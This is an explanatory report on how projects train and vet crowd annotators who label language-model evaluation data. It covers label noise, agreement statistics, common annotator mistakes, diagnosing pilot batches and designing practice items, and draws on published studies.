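# Training and Vetting Crowd Annotators for Language-Model Evaluation Data

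## Human labels in language-model evaluation and the three stages of training

An evaluation of a language model tests how well the model does some task. Researchers give the model a set of inputs, collect its outputs and score them. A program can do some of the scoring alone, for instance by running code the model has written. Much of the rest depends on labels from people, who judge whether an answer is correct, which of two replies is better, or whether a text breaks a rule. A person who assigns such labels, ratings or corrections is an annotator. A crowd annotator is an annotator recruited through an online platform or an open call.

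Crowd annotators usually start a task without knowing its rules, which can be complicated. Projects train them in up to three stages: self-study of written guidelines, live instruction, and an exam with known answers. What the training must achieve depends on how wrong labels affect the evaluation score, since some distort it far more than others.

### Where people's labels enter

Annotators may write reference answers, or choose the correct option, before any model is tested. A program then compares each output with the gold label, the answer that counts as correct. Experts usually set this label. Annotators may also judge a model's answers one at a time, or compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. When a second language model does the grading (an automated judge), people label a sample of the same outputs so that researchers can check its grades. A mistake in a reference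 answer lasts longest because it affects every model later run on the test.

One project can use labels in several of these ways. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model's replies read like a native speaker's in 47 language varieties. Annotators graded two replies to each prompt from 1 to 5, so the grades also give a preference. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used these grades to test automated judges. They then trained a small model with one such judge supplying the reward, and asked people in ten languages to compare its replies from before and after training. The human raters preferred the new replies 56% of the time and put the average gain at 0.36 of a grade. An automated judge preferred them 70% of the time in the same languages and put the gain at 0.86. The judge correctly found an improvement but overstated it by more than a factor of two,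 and the researchers needed human labels to discover this. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may do better.

### Label noise and what it does to a score

Label noise is the difference between the labels a project collects and the correct ones. It is common even in datasets that researchers have used for years. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) cites published estimates that 6.1% of labels are wrong in the test portion of CoNLL-2003 (a standard dataset for finding names in text), 23.9% in TACRED (relations between people, places and organisations), and up to 30% in GoEmotions (texts labelled with emotions).

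Some noise is random, as when an annotator gets tired, clicks the wrong button, or guesses. Other noise is systematic, meaning the same mistake recurs in the same direction, often because several annotators misread the same rule.

Take random noise first, in a task with two possible labels. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels, and suppose that the label errors have nothing to do with the model's errors. The model gets credit when it is right and the label is right, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *e*). It also gets credit when both are wrong, because with only two labels two wrong answers must match. That adds (1 − *a*)*e*. So

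measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If a model is right 95% of the time and 5% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905, and exactly half of its apparent mistakes are label errors.

Rearranging the same expression gives *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*), so each point of true accuracy adds only 1 − 2*e* points of measured accuracy, or 0.9 of a point in the example. A real gap of 5 points between two models shrinks to 4.5, and a flawless model cannot score above 95%. With more than two labels, a wrong answer matches a wrong label less often, and the score falls slightly further. With five labels and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the 95% model gets 90.3%. Random noise is a problem mostly at the top of the scale, where the best models differ by less than the noise. On average, though, it leaves the better model ahead as long as fewer than half of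 the labels are wrong.

Asking more people to label each item is also a cheap way to reduce random noise. If three annotators each err independently on 5% of items, the majority label is wrong on only about 0.7%.

Neither comfort holds for an error that the annotators share with the model. Drop the assumption of independence, and let *c* be the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. Measured accuracy becomes *a* − *e* + 2*c*. On a test of 1,000 items with 50 wrong labels, a model that truly misses 50 items can then score anything from 90% to 100%:

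| Items on which model and label are both wrong | Measured accuracy of a model that is truly 95% accurate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 2.5 (the average if errors are independent) | 90.5% |
| 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 100% |

Once the model shares more than half of the label errors, its score is higher than its true accuracy. The ranking of models can also be wrong, since a model that made no mistakes would score 95% on this test, below the model in the bottom row, which has learned the annotators' misreading. Adding annotators does not help if they read the same misleading sentence in the guidelines, because the majority will then make the same mistake.

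A model can come to share its graders' mistakes, most obviously through common data. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, point out that developers typically test a classifier on a held-out part of its training dataset, which makes systematic flaws in that dataset hard to see. They describe an image-recognition team that reported very high accuracy at telling criminals from non-criminals by their faces. The criminals' pictures were mugshots and the others came from professional profile pages, and critics concluded that the classifier had learned to detect smiles. The test images had the same flaw as the training images, so the high accuracy did not reveal it. A similar risk arises when a language model learns from one group of annotators and is then scored by another group using the same guidelines. The model and its graders could also make the same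 mistakes without any shared data, if both tend to take a confident tone for accuracy.

### Agreement, kappa and correctness

A project needs annotators because it doesn't know the correct labels, so it can't compute *e* directly. It can instead compute inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same item the same label.

Raw agreement flatters annotators when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each judge 200 replies as acceptable or unacceptable, with these results:

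| | B: acceptable | B: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **A: acceptable** | 145 | 15 |
| **A: unacceptable** | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 170 of 200 replies, or 0.85. But each of them calls 80% of the replies acceptable. Two people who handed out labels in those proportions without reading anything would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the annotators covered:

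kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. In the table, 0.53 is a fairer description than 0.85 because B agreed on only 25 of the 40 replies that A called unacceptable, and those replies are probably the ones the evaluation is meant to find. A widely used scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", although Klie and colleagues warn that such bands are arbitrary and that no level is right for every task.

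For more than two annotators, or when some labels are missing, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Chance-corrected measures can be misleading when a label is very rare. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had people read research papers in natural language processing and record, among many other things, whether each paper gave the annotators' nation of origin. The readers agreed on 88.7% of cases, but alpha was −0.05. Hardly any paper gave the information, so a few disputed cases determined alpha, and the researchers advise against interpreting that value as real disagreement.

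Alpha can also be misleadingly high, because on an ordered scale it can treat a near miss as a small disagreement. This is presumably why one automated judge in MENLO reached an alpha of 0.81 against the human grades but matched the human grade exactly on only 35% of replies.

None of these measures shows whether the labels are correct. Two annotators who share a misreading that spoils 5% of items, and who make no other mistakes, will agree on everything and have a kappa of 1, even though one label in twenty is wrong. Two others who each make random mistakes on 5% of items will agree only 90.5% of the time (by the same arithmetic as for the model above), but they are in a better position than the first pair because a third opinion would correct most of their errors. Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* that agreement metrics miss a misunderstanding that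 all the annotators share. Low agreement doesn't prove that labels are bad either, since some questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, may have no single right answer.

An instructor who explains a rule wrongly to everyone will raise agreement just as surely as one who explains it well. When judging a training programme, evidence that it makes labels more consistent is therefore weaker than evidence that it makes them more correct. Showing that labels are more correct requires gold labels from outside the group.

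### The three stages in one programme

Whitehouse and colleagues describe in unusual detail the training that two groups of annotators received for MENLO. An outside vendor supplied the first group, with three people for each of the 47 language varieties. The researchers hired the second group, whom they call experts, after a half-hour language interview, with one person for each of 43 varieties.

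The experts began their training by studying the written guidelines on their own, before anyone taught them. The guidelines define each label and explain how to decide hard cases, and this stage is meant to replace annotators' private definitions with shared ones. Without shared definitions, one annotator will call a reply "helpful" because it solves the problem and another because it sounds kind. Under the MENLO guidelines, a helpful tone requires both an attempt to do what the user asked and some emotional engagement. For local factuality, a reply with a few factual mistakes gets a 2, and one with no obvious errors but some misleading claims gets a 3.

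However, a person who only reads a rule can misunderstand it, apply it carefully, and never find out. In the live sessions, the researchers walked through the guidelines and explained the process, and annotators could ask questions. Such sessions also let an instructor notice when several people have misunderstood a rule in the same way, an error that agreement figures hide. The account of these sessions describes explanation but not live correction, in which an instructor corrects an annotator's own judgment in conversation. The researchers recorded the training sessions so that annotators could go back to them. Once the experts were at work, there were also question-and-answer sessions two or three times a week.

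The last stage was a set of practice tests, one for each of the four qualities that MENLO measures: fluency, tone, local tone and local factuality. The researchers had labelled the test items themselves, and annotators who scored below 80% accuracy against those labels went back for retraining. A qualification exam like this is meant to identify the people for whom the earlier stages did not work, so that a project does not have to rely on the annotators' word that they understood.

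That last rule affects how to interpret results from programmes like this one. A group's average can rise because people who fail learn more and try again, which is a learning effect, or because they leave, which is a selection effect and raises the average even if nobody has learned anything. MENLO probably had some of both, since it also describes screening tests that filtered out unreliable annotators.

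The vendor's annotators, who are the closer match to a crowd, were trained differently. They got a walkthrough video, clarification documents and practice quizzes, then took a qualification quiz with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about the guidelines and some sample ratings. After that, they took the same practice tests, with the same 80% mark. The description of their training includes a weekly live session during the work but none before the exam. So the project's best-documented full training sequence is for a few dozen hired specialists, while the larger vendor group had self-study and exams.

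The exam also had limits. Its items were in English, although nearly all of the work was in other languages, so passing it showed that annotators knew the rules but showed less about how well they would apply them in a language such as Bengali. The answer key was also the researchers' own judgment, and they had struggled to agree with each other in an early pilot on local tone in five languages they speak. If they had interpreted a rule poorly, the exam would have passed annotators who shared that interpretation.

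Between the pilot and the final dataset, agreement on local tone in the five pilot languages rose from 0.75 to 0.84, counting two grades for the same item as agreeing if they differ by no more than one point. German rose from 0.74 to 0.92, while Italian fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Across all four qualities the change was smaller, from 0.75 in the five pilot languages to 0.80 in all 47, and local factuality stayed at 0.78. The measure is lenient, since two people picking grades from 1 to 5 uniformly at random would be within a point of each other 52% of the time. A bigger problem is that the researchers also rewrote the prompts, clarified the guidelines and began moving to a better annotation tool between the two rounds. Training may have helped, but the comparison can't separate its effect from the effects of those changes, so MENLO is poor evidence that the stages work, though it illustrates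 well how they fit together.

### How often papers describe any training

Most papers report even less about training. In a study first released as a preprint in 2019, Geiger and colleagues examined papers that trained classifiers on Twitter data. Of the 74 that had collected new labels from people, 11 (about 15%) gave any details of training. The researchers counted training only if it was interactive, with a chance for annotators to receive feedback or discuss the task, typically in a live session or a regular meeting. They classed watching a video or studying a detailed set of rules as instructions, and 43% of the papers reported instructions with definitions or examples. By this definition, the self-study in MENLO would not count as training, and the vendor's annotators would have had none before their exam. The researchers were not very concerned about the low figure, since many labelling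 tasks probably need no special training.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined a far larger sample of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main natural language processing conferences and in one of the field's journals. Papers reported training for 18.7% of the tasks, and the share rose from 12.9% in 2018–2021 to 21.0% in 2022–2025. The study used a broad definition that counted any preliminary training, including trial studies, earlier hands-on experience with the annotation tool, and calibration sessions, in which annotators compare their labels on the same items and settle how the rules apply.

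The 15% and 18.7% figures cannot be compared directly to measure progress, because one counts papers and the other counts tasks, of which a paper may have several. They also cover different fields. The later definition is much looser, so the strict one would probably have produced a lower figure on the same papers. The rise within the 2018–2025 data is better evidence of change because the definition stayed fixed.

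A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the data for the later survey. On the question of training, it agreed with the researchers' final answers for 87.5% of 64 sampled tasks, slightly more often than two human readers agreed with each other. The researchers caution that their rates may still be too high for the field as a whole, because they searched for papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract, and such papers may describe it more fully.

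Researchers may have trained annotators without reporting it, since papers are short. Klie and colleagues, who read 591 publications that introduced text datasets, also found that authors rarely mention training. They add that few studies have closely examined how any of the usual quality measures affects the labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers left out training, recruitment and quality control more often when people were evaluating a model's output, the work that matters most for this report, than when they were building a dataset. The number of such evaluation tasks grew sharply after 2022.

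## Mistakes new annotators make

New annotators may mislabel an item because they misunderstood a rule, overlooked something or never read the item. The label alone doesn't reveal the cause, and each cause needs a different remedy, so a project has to find out why early labels are wrong before deciding what to teach. Few studies count errors by cause. The best accounts come from rather different tasks, and in some of them the annotators were students or specialists rather than crowd workers.

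### Confused categories and missing details

Annotators often notice a real problem but put it in the wrong category. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues hired crowd annotators to mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. The researchers checked 108 of the marks and judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct and 31 incorrect, and could not decide on 7. In the other 17, about a third of the 48 clear mistakes, the annotator had chosen the wrong category. The categories included "misleading", "incoherent" and "contradictory", which overlap a good deal in everyday speech. The annotators made these mistakes even though they had passed a qualification exam.

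*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) describes how two students misread the annotation guidelines. Students labelled sentences from German restaurant reviews with the sentiment towards food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general. They were supposed to leave a category blank if the sentence did not mention it, but two students marked it "neutral", so a sentence about food and service also got neutral labels for ambience and price. The students had written guidelines and an instructional video. Three of them labelled each batch of 200 sentences. Their agreement, given as an F1 score that measures how far two people's sets of labels overlap, was about 51% and 52% in two of the five batches and 82% to 85% in the others.

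The mistakes had little effect on the final dataset. Four models trained on the students' majority labels scored within a point of the same models trained on an expert's labels, probably because only one student in each bad batch had misread the rule and the other two outvoted them. The researchers added a warning to the interface before crowd annotators did the same task. Crowd agreement was 79% overall, but the crowd annotators were not the same people as the students, so the comparison can't show how much the warning helped.

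Some categories have technical names that newcomers don't know or use loosely. The best evidence for this comes from video description, a different task from judging model answers. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked untrained crowd annotators to describe the subject, background, motion and camera in detail, and gave them no other rules. Annotators called a high viewpoint a "bird's-eye view", which in film-making means looking straight down, and a shot of a whole body a "close-up". They called an ordinary building a "circular tower" because a fisheye lens had bent its straight lines. One annotator plainly noticed a dolly zoom, in which the camera moves while zooming the opposite way, but had no word for it and described it as a "weird warping effect".

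The same captions left a lot out. They averaged about 110 words, against about 405 for the project's finished captions. The researchers rated them 3.4 or 3.5 out of 5 for subjects, scenes and motion, but only 2.4 for spatial layout and 2.5 for camera work. The word counts overstate the problem, though. A language model drafted the long captions, and some of the omissions count as mistakes only under a specification that the crowd annotators had never seen, which required details such as camera shake or changes of focus.

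Annotators who know the rules still miss instances. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), annotators marked certain kinds of phrase in language models' responses. During codebook development, they often disagreed because one had missed an instance that another had noticed, and the one who missed it would later agree that it was valid. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 students label sentences from TED talks by the kind of evaluation they express (a feeling, a judgment of a person, or an appreciation of a thing). In one long sentence, biologists get "furious" with the speaker because there is "absolutely" no evidence yet of life beyond Earth. One student labelled only the first clause and the other only the second, so each missed half. The researchers suggest splitting long sentences into clauses before labelling, which changes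 the task rather than the training.

### Judging a model's answer

Model output usually reads well whether or not it is true, which causes its own kind of annotation error. SC-G4 is a benchmark of 1,835 questions that GPT-4 wrote to expose its own weaknesses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built it in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* by showing annotators each question with GPT-4's answer and asking them to mark the answer correct or incorrect. Annotators could adapt a correct answer as the gold answer, and had to repair an incorrect one.

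The researchers watched for correct answers marked wrong, wrong answers marked correct, and wrong GPT-4 answers that annotators had copied unchanged into the answer key. They also looked for gold answers too short to understand without GPT-4's answer. Annotators could use search engines and other tools to check facts.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) measured how readily people accept a faulty text. They asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether short texts, many of them written by models, were factually consistent with a source. Three workers labelled each of 400 items. Of the items that all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent. By majority vote, the workers called 75.8% of the items consistent, while the share in the original labels was between 11% and 53%, depending on the dataset.

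Some of those workers were probably not trying very hard, but experts also tend to accept flawed texts. Two of the researchers labelled 222 of the harder items and then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed, 69% went from consistent to inconsistent, because one of them had found a flaw that the other had overlooked. Annotators therefore accept wrong answers partly because they miss flaws. They can approve a text after one quick reading, but have to find a flaw to reject it.

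An answer can also reach the right result by wrong steps. One SC-G4 question asks how many words end in "s" in a sentence praising the goaltender Henrik Lundqvist. GPT-4 answered three, listing "Lundqvist", "as" and "goaltenders". The total is right, but GPT-4 wrongly included "Lundqvist" and missed "is". The correct label is therefore "incorrect". A new annotator who checks only the total will pass the answer.

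Whether an answer with the right final number but faulty reasoning counts as correct depends on the guidelines. It would pass a test that scores only final numbers, but Chen and colleagues require annotators to check any reasoning steps an answer contains. They also count a reply that finds no relevant information as correct when the question asks about something that does not exist. Annotators could not be sure of either rule from common sense alone, and an untrained annotator could easily mark the second kind of reply down as unhelpful.

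A project can also give half-right answers their own label. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators check the errors that an automated judge reports. One of the three labels is for cases where the judge points to the right place but explains the error badly, so annotators don't have to choose between passing and failing it.

### Private standards and personal readings

An annotator using a graded scale can understand every item and still judge it by the wrong standard. King, Burleigh and Smith (2026), in *Managing Subjectivity in Data Annotation*, describe a project in which specialists rated answers to career questions for completeness, coherence and correctness. Many rated harshly at first because they compared each answer with what they would have written or expected it to be perfect. Machine-learning experts then explained that annotators should judge each answer on its own merits, and that the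 project could use bad answers as well as good ones. King and colleagues report that this changed how the specialists approached the task, but give no figures. Expertise may well make overly harsh ratings more likely, since an expert can usually think of something to add to an answer.

Uniformly harsh grading does little damage if the scores are used only to rank models. It matters when strict and lenient annotators grade different models, or when there is a fixed passing grade.

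Personal interpretation is harder to classify as an error, because some tasks forbid it and others depend on it. Cen and colleagues allow captions to describe only what a viewer can observe, so words like "inspiring" break their rules. Imamovic and colleagues asked students to interpret feelings, but only the speaker's own, and one student broke that rule by labelling the feelings of some people who had not liked the music. Another student took the sentence "We have knowledge" as plain fact, while a fellow student and the senior researcher, whose labels served as the gold standard, read implied appreciation into it. Imamovic and colleagues attribute the literal label to tiredness, poor concentration or the lack of discussion between annotators, but it could just as well be a reasonable reading. Their guidelines asked for the overall meaning of each sentence and did not specify whether to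 focus on explicit or implied evaluation, and the researchers accept that this lowered agreement.

### Careless and copied work

Nahum and colleagues asked their workers for a short explanation with every label, and this exposed a great deal of bad work. The workers had each completed at least 50 approved tasks on the platform, with an approval rate of 97% or more. The researchers reviewed every submission by hand. They approved 1,200 and rejected 1,163, or 49.2%. The main reasons were:

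- the explanation was missing or meaningless;
- the worker had obviously pasted the same text across different items;
- the explanation contradicted the label;
- the worker had copied the explanation from the source or from the statement under test.

Submissions took 2 minutes 20 seconds on average. Approved ones averaged 3 minutes, which implies that rejected ones averaged about 1 minute 40 seconds.

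Some of this may have come from honest confusion rather than cheating, since a confused worker can also write an explanation that contradicts the label. The workers also had only a short page of instructions, so the figure is weak evidence about crowds that a project has trained. The labels that passed review were still poor. Agreement among the approved submissions was barely above chance, with a Fleiss's kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.07. The review had removed visibly careless work, but plenty of the work that looked sincere was wrong.

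### Diagnosing a pilot batch

Project leads can find the causes of mistakes in a new project by giving a few new annotators the same small batch of items with gold labels and asking for a one-line reason with each label. They can then tally the annotators' labels against the gold ones.

Suppose that ten annotators each check 30 claims from model answers against a source. A claim is "supported" if the source backs it, "contradicted" if the source conflicts with it, and "not in source" otherwise. The numbers are invented:

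| Gold label (illustrative data) | Annotators chose "supported" | Annotators chose "contradicted" | Annotators chose "not in source" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (12 claims) | 115 | 2 | 3 |
| Contradicted (9 claims) | 4 | 81 | 5 |
| Not in source (9 claims) | 48 | 4 | 38 |

The annotators match the gold labels 234 times out of 300 (78%), and 48 of the 66 errors fall in one cell. Splitting that cell by annotator and by claim, and reading the annotators' reasons, can help show why.

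Five annotators account for 38 of the 48 errors, spread over eight claims, and give reasons such as "this is true". They have misread the rule, taking "supported" to mean that the claim is true rather than that this source backs it. The other ten errors all concern the ninth claim, which every annotator called "supported". Someone rereads the source and finds the claim in a picture caption, so the gold label is wrong.

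In a smaller cell, five annotators chose "not in source" for a claim that a law took effect in March, while the other five chose "contradicted". The source mentions only that parliament passed the law in April. The guidelines are unclear here because they don't cover conflicts that an annotator has to infer. The last 13 errors are scattered slips, which the annotators correct as soon as they see the items again.

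| Cause (illustrative data) | Errors | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Misread rule | 38 | Teach the five annotators what "supported" means |
| Wrong gold label | 10 | Correct it and score everyone again |
| Unclear guideline | 5 | Add a rule about inferred conflicts |
| Slips | 13 | Have more than one person label each item |

Correcting the gold label raises the average score from 78% to 81%, and it reaches 94% if the five annotators then learn the rule. If the project had instead used the uncorrected batch as an exam with a pass mark of 80%, and the other errors were spread evenly, the five who misread the rule would have scored about 65% and failed, while the rest would have scored about 91%. The average would have risen because the low scorers were removed, and the project would have lost half its candidates because they misunderstood one word.

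Most of an annotator's errors can have a single cause. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a human annotator checked 300 verdicts from an automated judge on whether a generated text gave the patient a certain diagnosis. The method would be the same for checking people. The judge had made 19 false positives and no false negatives, and in 15 of the 19 its only evidence was symptoms. When the researchers reviewed its symptom-only positives, they reversed 890 of 1,084 labels on model output. They found the cause by sorting the errors by type of evidence, since a count of labels alone would have shown only that the judge gave too many positive verdicts.

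A small number of similar errors can be due to chance. An annotator who randomly mislabels 5% of claims has about a 6% chance of getting two or more of eight similar claims wrong, but only a 0.6% chance of getting three or more wrong. Three errors of the same kind are therefore worth discussing with the annotator, though two prove little.

The hardest causes of disagreement to tell apart are a wrong gold label and a misreading that all the annotators share, because in both cases they all disagree with the gold label in the same way. Nahum and colleagues found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels in their four datasets. In one item, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the dataset treated "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, when the Hindi and Yoruba annotators both disagreed with the lead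 annotator's English labels, the lead annotator was wrong.

Annotators can also be at fault. On TED talks about entertainment, Imamovic and colleagues' students agreed fairly well with each other about which sentences were evaluative, but agreement was among the lowest of all topics once the senior researcher's labels were included. The researchers suspect the students were wrong, but it is hard to be sure with only one person's labels as gold. Someone has to reread the items, preferably not the person who wrote the gold labels.

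### When to teach, rewrite or reject

Instruction should work best when a clear rule exists and the annotator misunderstands it or has never heard it. The "neutral" labels, the film terms, the count that came out right by accident and the specialists' harsh grades are all mistakes of this kind. An instructor can explain the rule in a minute or two, and the annotator can apply it to the next item.

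Teaching probably does less to prevent omissions. Annotators can be taught what to look for, and a checklist can remind them, but Nahum and colleagues' experts knew exactly what to look for and still missed inconsistencies. Shorter items and a second reader seem more promising.

If annotators split on an item and both sides can defend their labels from the guidelines, the guidelines need rewriting. In a harder version of their task, Donhauser and colleagues also had annotators mark the exact words that named each aspect. The two experts who made the reference labels agreed only 63% of the time on the first batch. They discussed their disagreements and refined the rules for things like job titles and generic expressions, and by the last batch they agreed 77% of the time. Crowd annotators, working on other sentences from the same source, reached 32% agreement, often marking phrases that were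 too long or breaking one phrase into several. Some of that gap is surely a lack of skill or care, but an instructor could not have taught the crowd rules that the experts were still working out.

It is appropriate to reject annotators who copy work or who repeat an error after a clear correction. A low score alone is a poor reason to reject someone before anyone has explained the mistake. A student who marks every unmentioned category "neutral" may score as badly as someone who clicks at random, but the student's errors are consistent, and one sentence of explanation might correct them.

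## Self-study with guidelines, worked examples and practice items

Projects can put that sentence of explanation in the self-study material, so that every candidate reads it before labelling anything. The material usually starts with definitions and clear examples, followed by borderline cases, perhaps a recorded walkthrough, and finally practice items that show the answer and the reason for it. This order is mostly common sense, since candidates need to learn a rule before they can practise it.

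### From definitions to a recorded walkthrough

A good definition covers what a label excludes as well as what it includes. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) asked crowd annotators which of two short texts used more persuasive language, and by how much. Their guide told annotators to judge whether a text tries to persuade, regardless of its effect on them, and to ignore spelling and grammar mistakes. It also defined each point on the scale in everyday words. For example, "marginally more" is for pairs where the annotator can barely choose, and "heavily more" is for pairs where they can point to clear reasons. This wording should reduce the influence of annotators' personal standards, such as those that made King and colleagues' specialists grade so harshly.

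Pauli and colleagues' annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 on the resulting six-point scale. This agreement is only partly due to the guide, because the researchers also recruited people with humanities degrees and had 15.9% of the annotations redone.

The wording of guidelines can change the labels. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites studies of emotion labelling in which the perspective annotators had to take affected the quality and distribution of their labels. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators agreed much more often on what to highlight after a major rewrite of the guidelines on highlighting. They had also discussed their disagreements, and both were co-authors of the work, so the new guidelines might have helped an outside annotator less.

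Positive examples show typical cases of a label, and negative examples show where it stops applying. The most useful pairs probably differ in a single detail. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) asked crowd annotators whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a certain place. Under the official rules, a national official counts as living in her country, but a city official does not count as living in her city. Few people would guess that from the words "lived in". The researchers reduced the guidelines to five rules with short names, so that annotators could cite them when they argued about an answer. Feedback on practice items can use the same names.

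Borderline cases deserve space because annotators disagree most on them. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd annotators labelled up to 20 texts each, and disagreed more on texts that other people or language models had also disagreed on. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) recommends showing annotators examples of difficult cases with the criteria for deciding them. Such examples only work if the guidelines settle the case. When new annotators do poorly on items with gold labels, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) recommends clarifying the guidelines rather than retraining the annotators.

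In a recorded walkthrough, an experienced annotator labels a few items and explains each step. The recording can show the annotator's method, such as going back to the source before judging each claim, as well as the label and perhaps the reason that a written example would give.

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers revised training material after seeing annotators' first attempts. The annotators wrote conversations to test language models that answer from retrieved documents. One group worked for an outside company and received videos and slides through an intermediary. Their first conversations were too easy for the model, so the researchers clarified the slides and added examples of weak questions next to improved ones. The model's answers needed editing in 1.1 of about four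 turns per conversation in the pilot, and in 3.0 after the changes. The researchers had also added hints and a final checklist to the annotation tool, so the new examples may account for only part of the increase.

### Choosing and writing practice items

A practice item makes the candidate commit to a label before seeing the right one. Chen, Bragg and colleagues found in their pilots that instructions and a single sample problem were not enough. Many annotators rushed, and some argued about answers without understanding the basic rules. The researchers then put quiz questions between the rules, each after the concept it tested, and gave feedback on every answer. This was a form of gated instruction, in which candidates who fail the quiz cannot continue. Pauli and colleagues used four rehearsal items with feedback, partly to teach the scale and partly to let candidates decide whether the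 task suited them.

With so few items, a project's choice of items matters a great deal. The invented pilot in the previous section had 30 claims. Once the one wrong gold label was corrected, eight of them could reveal that a candidate takes "supported" to mean "true". Four claims drawn at random would include none of those eight about 27% of the time, and a candidate who had misread the rule could then get every practice item right. If a misreading affects only one item in 20, four random items will include no affected item 81% of the time.

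Project leads should therefore choose items using the tally of early errors. For each rule that annotators misread, project leads can write one item that candidates will mislabel if they misread the rule, and a similar-looking one that they will mislabel if they overcorrect. Project leads can also base the wrong answer options on mistakes they expect. Chen, Bragg and colleagues had annotators pick the best justification for an answer from a list where the bad justifications cited no rule, cited one incorrectly or inferred too much from the sentence.

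The following invented item targets the misreading of "supported":

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Use the passage to say when the Eiffel Tower opened and how tall it is. Passage: "The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1889, during the World's Fair in Paris. Many artists had objected to it." |
| Model answer | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and is 330 metres tall." |
| Claim to label | The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall. |
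| Plausible wrong label | Supported |
| Correct label | Not in source |
| Feedback | "The claim is true, but the passage doesn't give the tower's height. 'Supported' means that the passage backs the claim, so find the sentence that backs it before you choose this label. 'Contradicted' would also be wrong, because nothing in the passage conflicts with 330 metres." |

The item is tempting because many candidates know the height or can look it up in seconds. The feedback starts with what they got right, then gives the rule and a check to use on the next claim.

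A companion item could use a passage that wrongly gives the height as 300 metres, with a model answer that repeats the figure. The correct label is then "supported", even though the claim is false. A candidate who learned only to distrust stated heights from the first item will get this one wrong.

### Short training in spotting machine-written text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether a few minutes of such material improve people's judgment in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. They asked crowd annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020. This label suits an experiment because the researchers know where each text came from, though it isn't a typical evaluation label.

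Each annotator judged five texts. The researchers first tested 390 people without training, then gave 1,170 others one of three trainings:

- **Instructions** told them to look for repetition and factual mistakes, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
- **Examples** had them judge three practice texts, and showed the answer and a short explanation after each.
- **Comparison** put each of those practice texts beside one of the opposite origin and asked which was the machine's, followed by the same explanations.

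Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Training | All texts | Stories | News | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Instructions | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Examples | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Comparison | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Only the overall gain from examples was statistically significant (p < 0.003 after adjustment for multiple comparisons). This gain was small, a quarter of a standard deviation, and was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The untrained group came from an earlier round, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to be trained or untrained.

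The examples changed annotators' reasons and confidence more than their accuracy. In samples of 150 comments, the share of reasons about a text's content, rather than its form or what machines can do, doubled from 25% to 50%. The share of "definitely" ratings rose from about 50% to 65%, much more than accuracy did. Asking these annotators whether the training had helped might have produced a misleadingly positive answer.

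More practice seems to work better, even when a much stronger model wrote the texts. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They randomly chose some participants to see the right answer after every pair, without explanation. These participants were right 65.1% of the time, against 55.4% for the rest. Their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair, while the others did not improve. The accuracies can't be compared directly with those of Clark and colleagues, because seeing two texts side by side probably makes the task easier.

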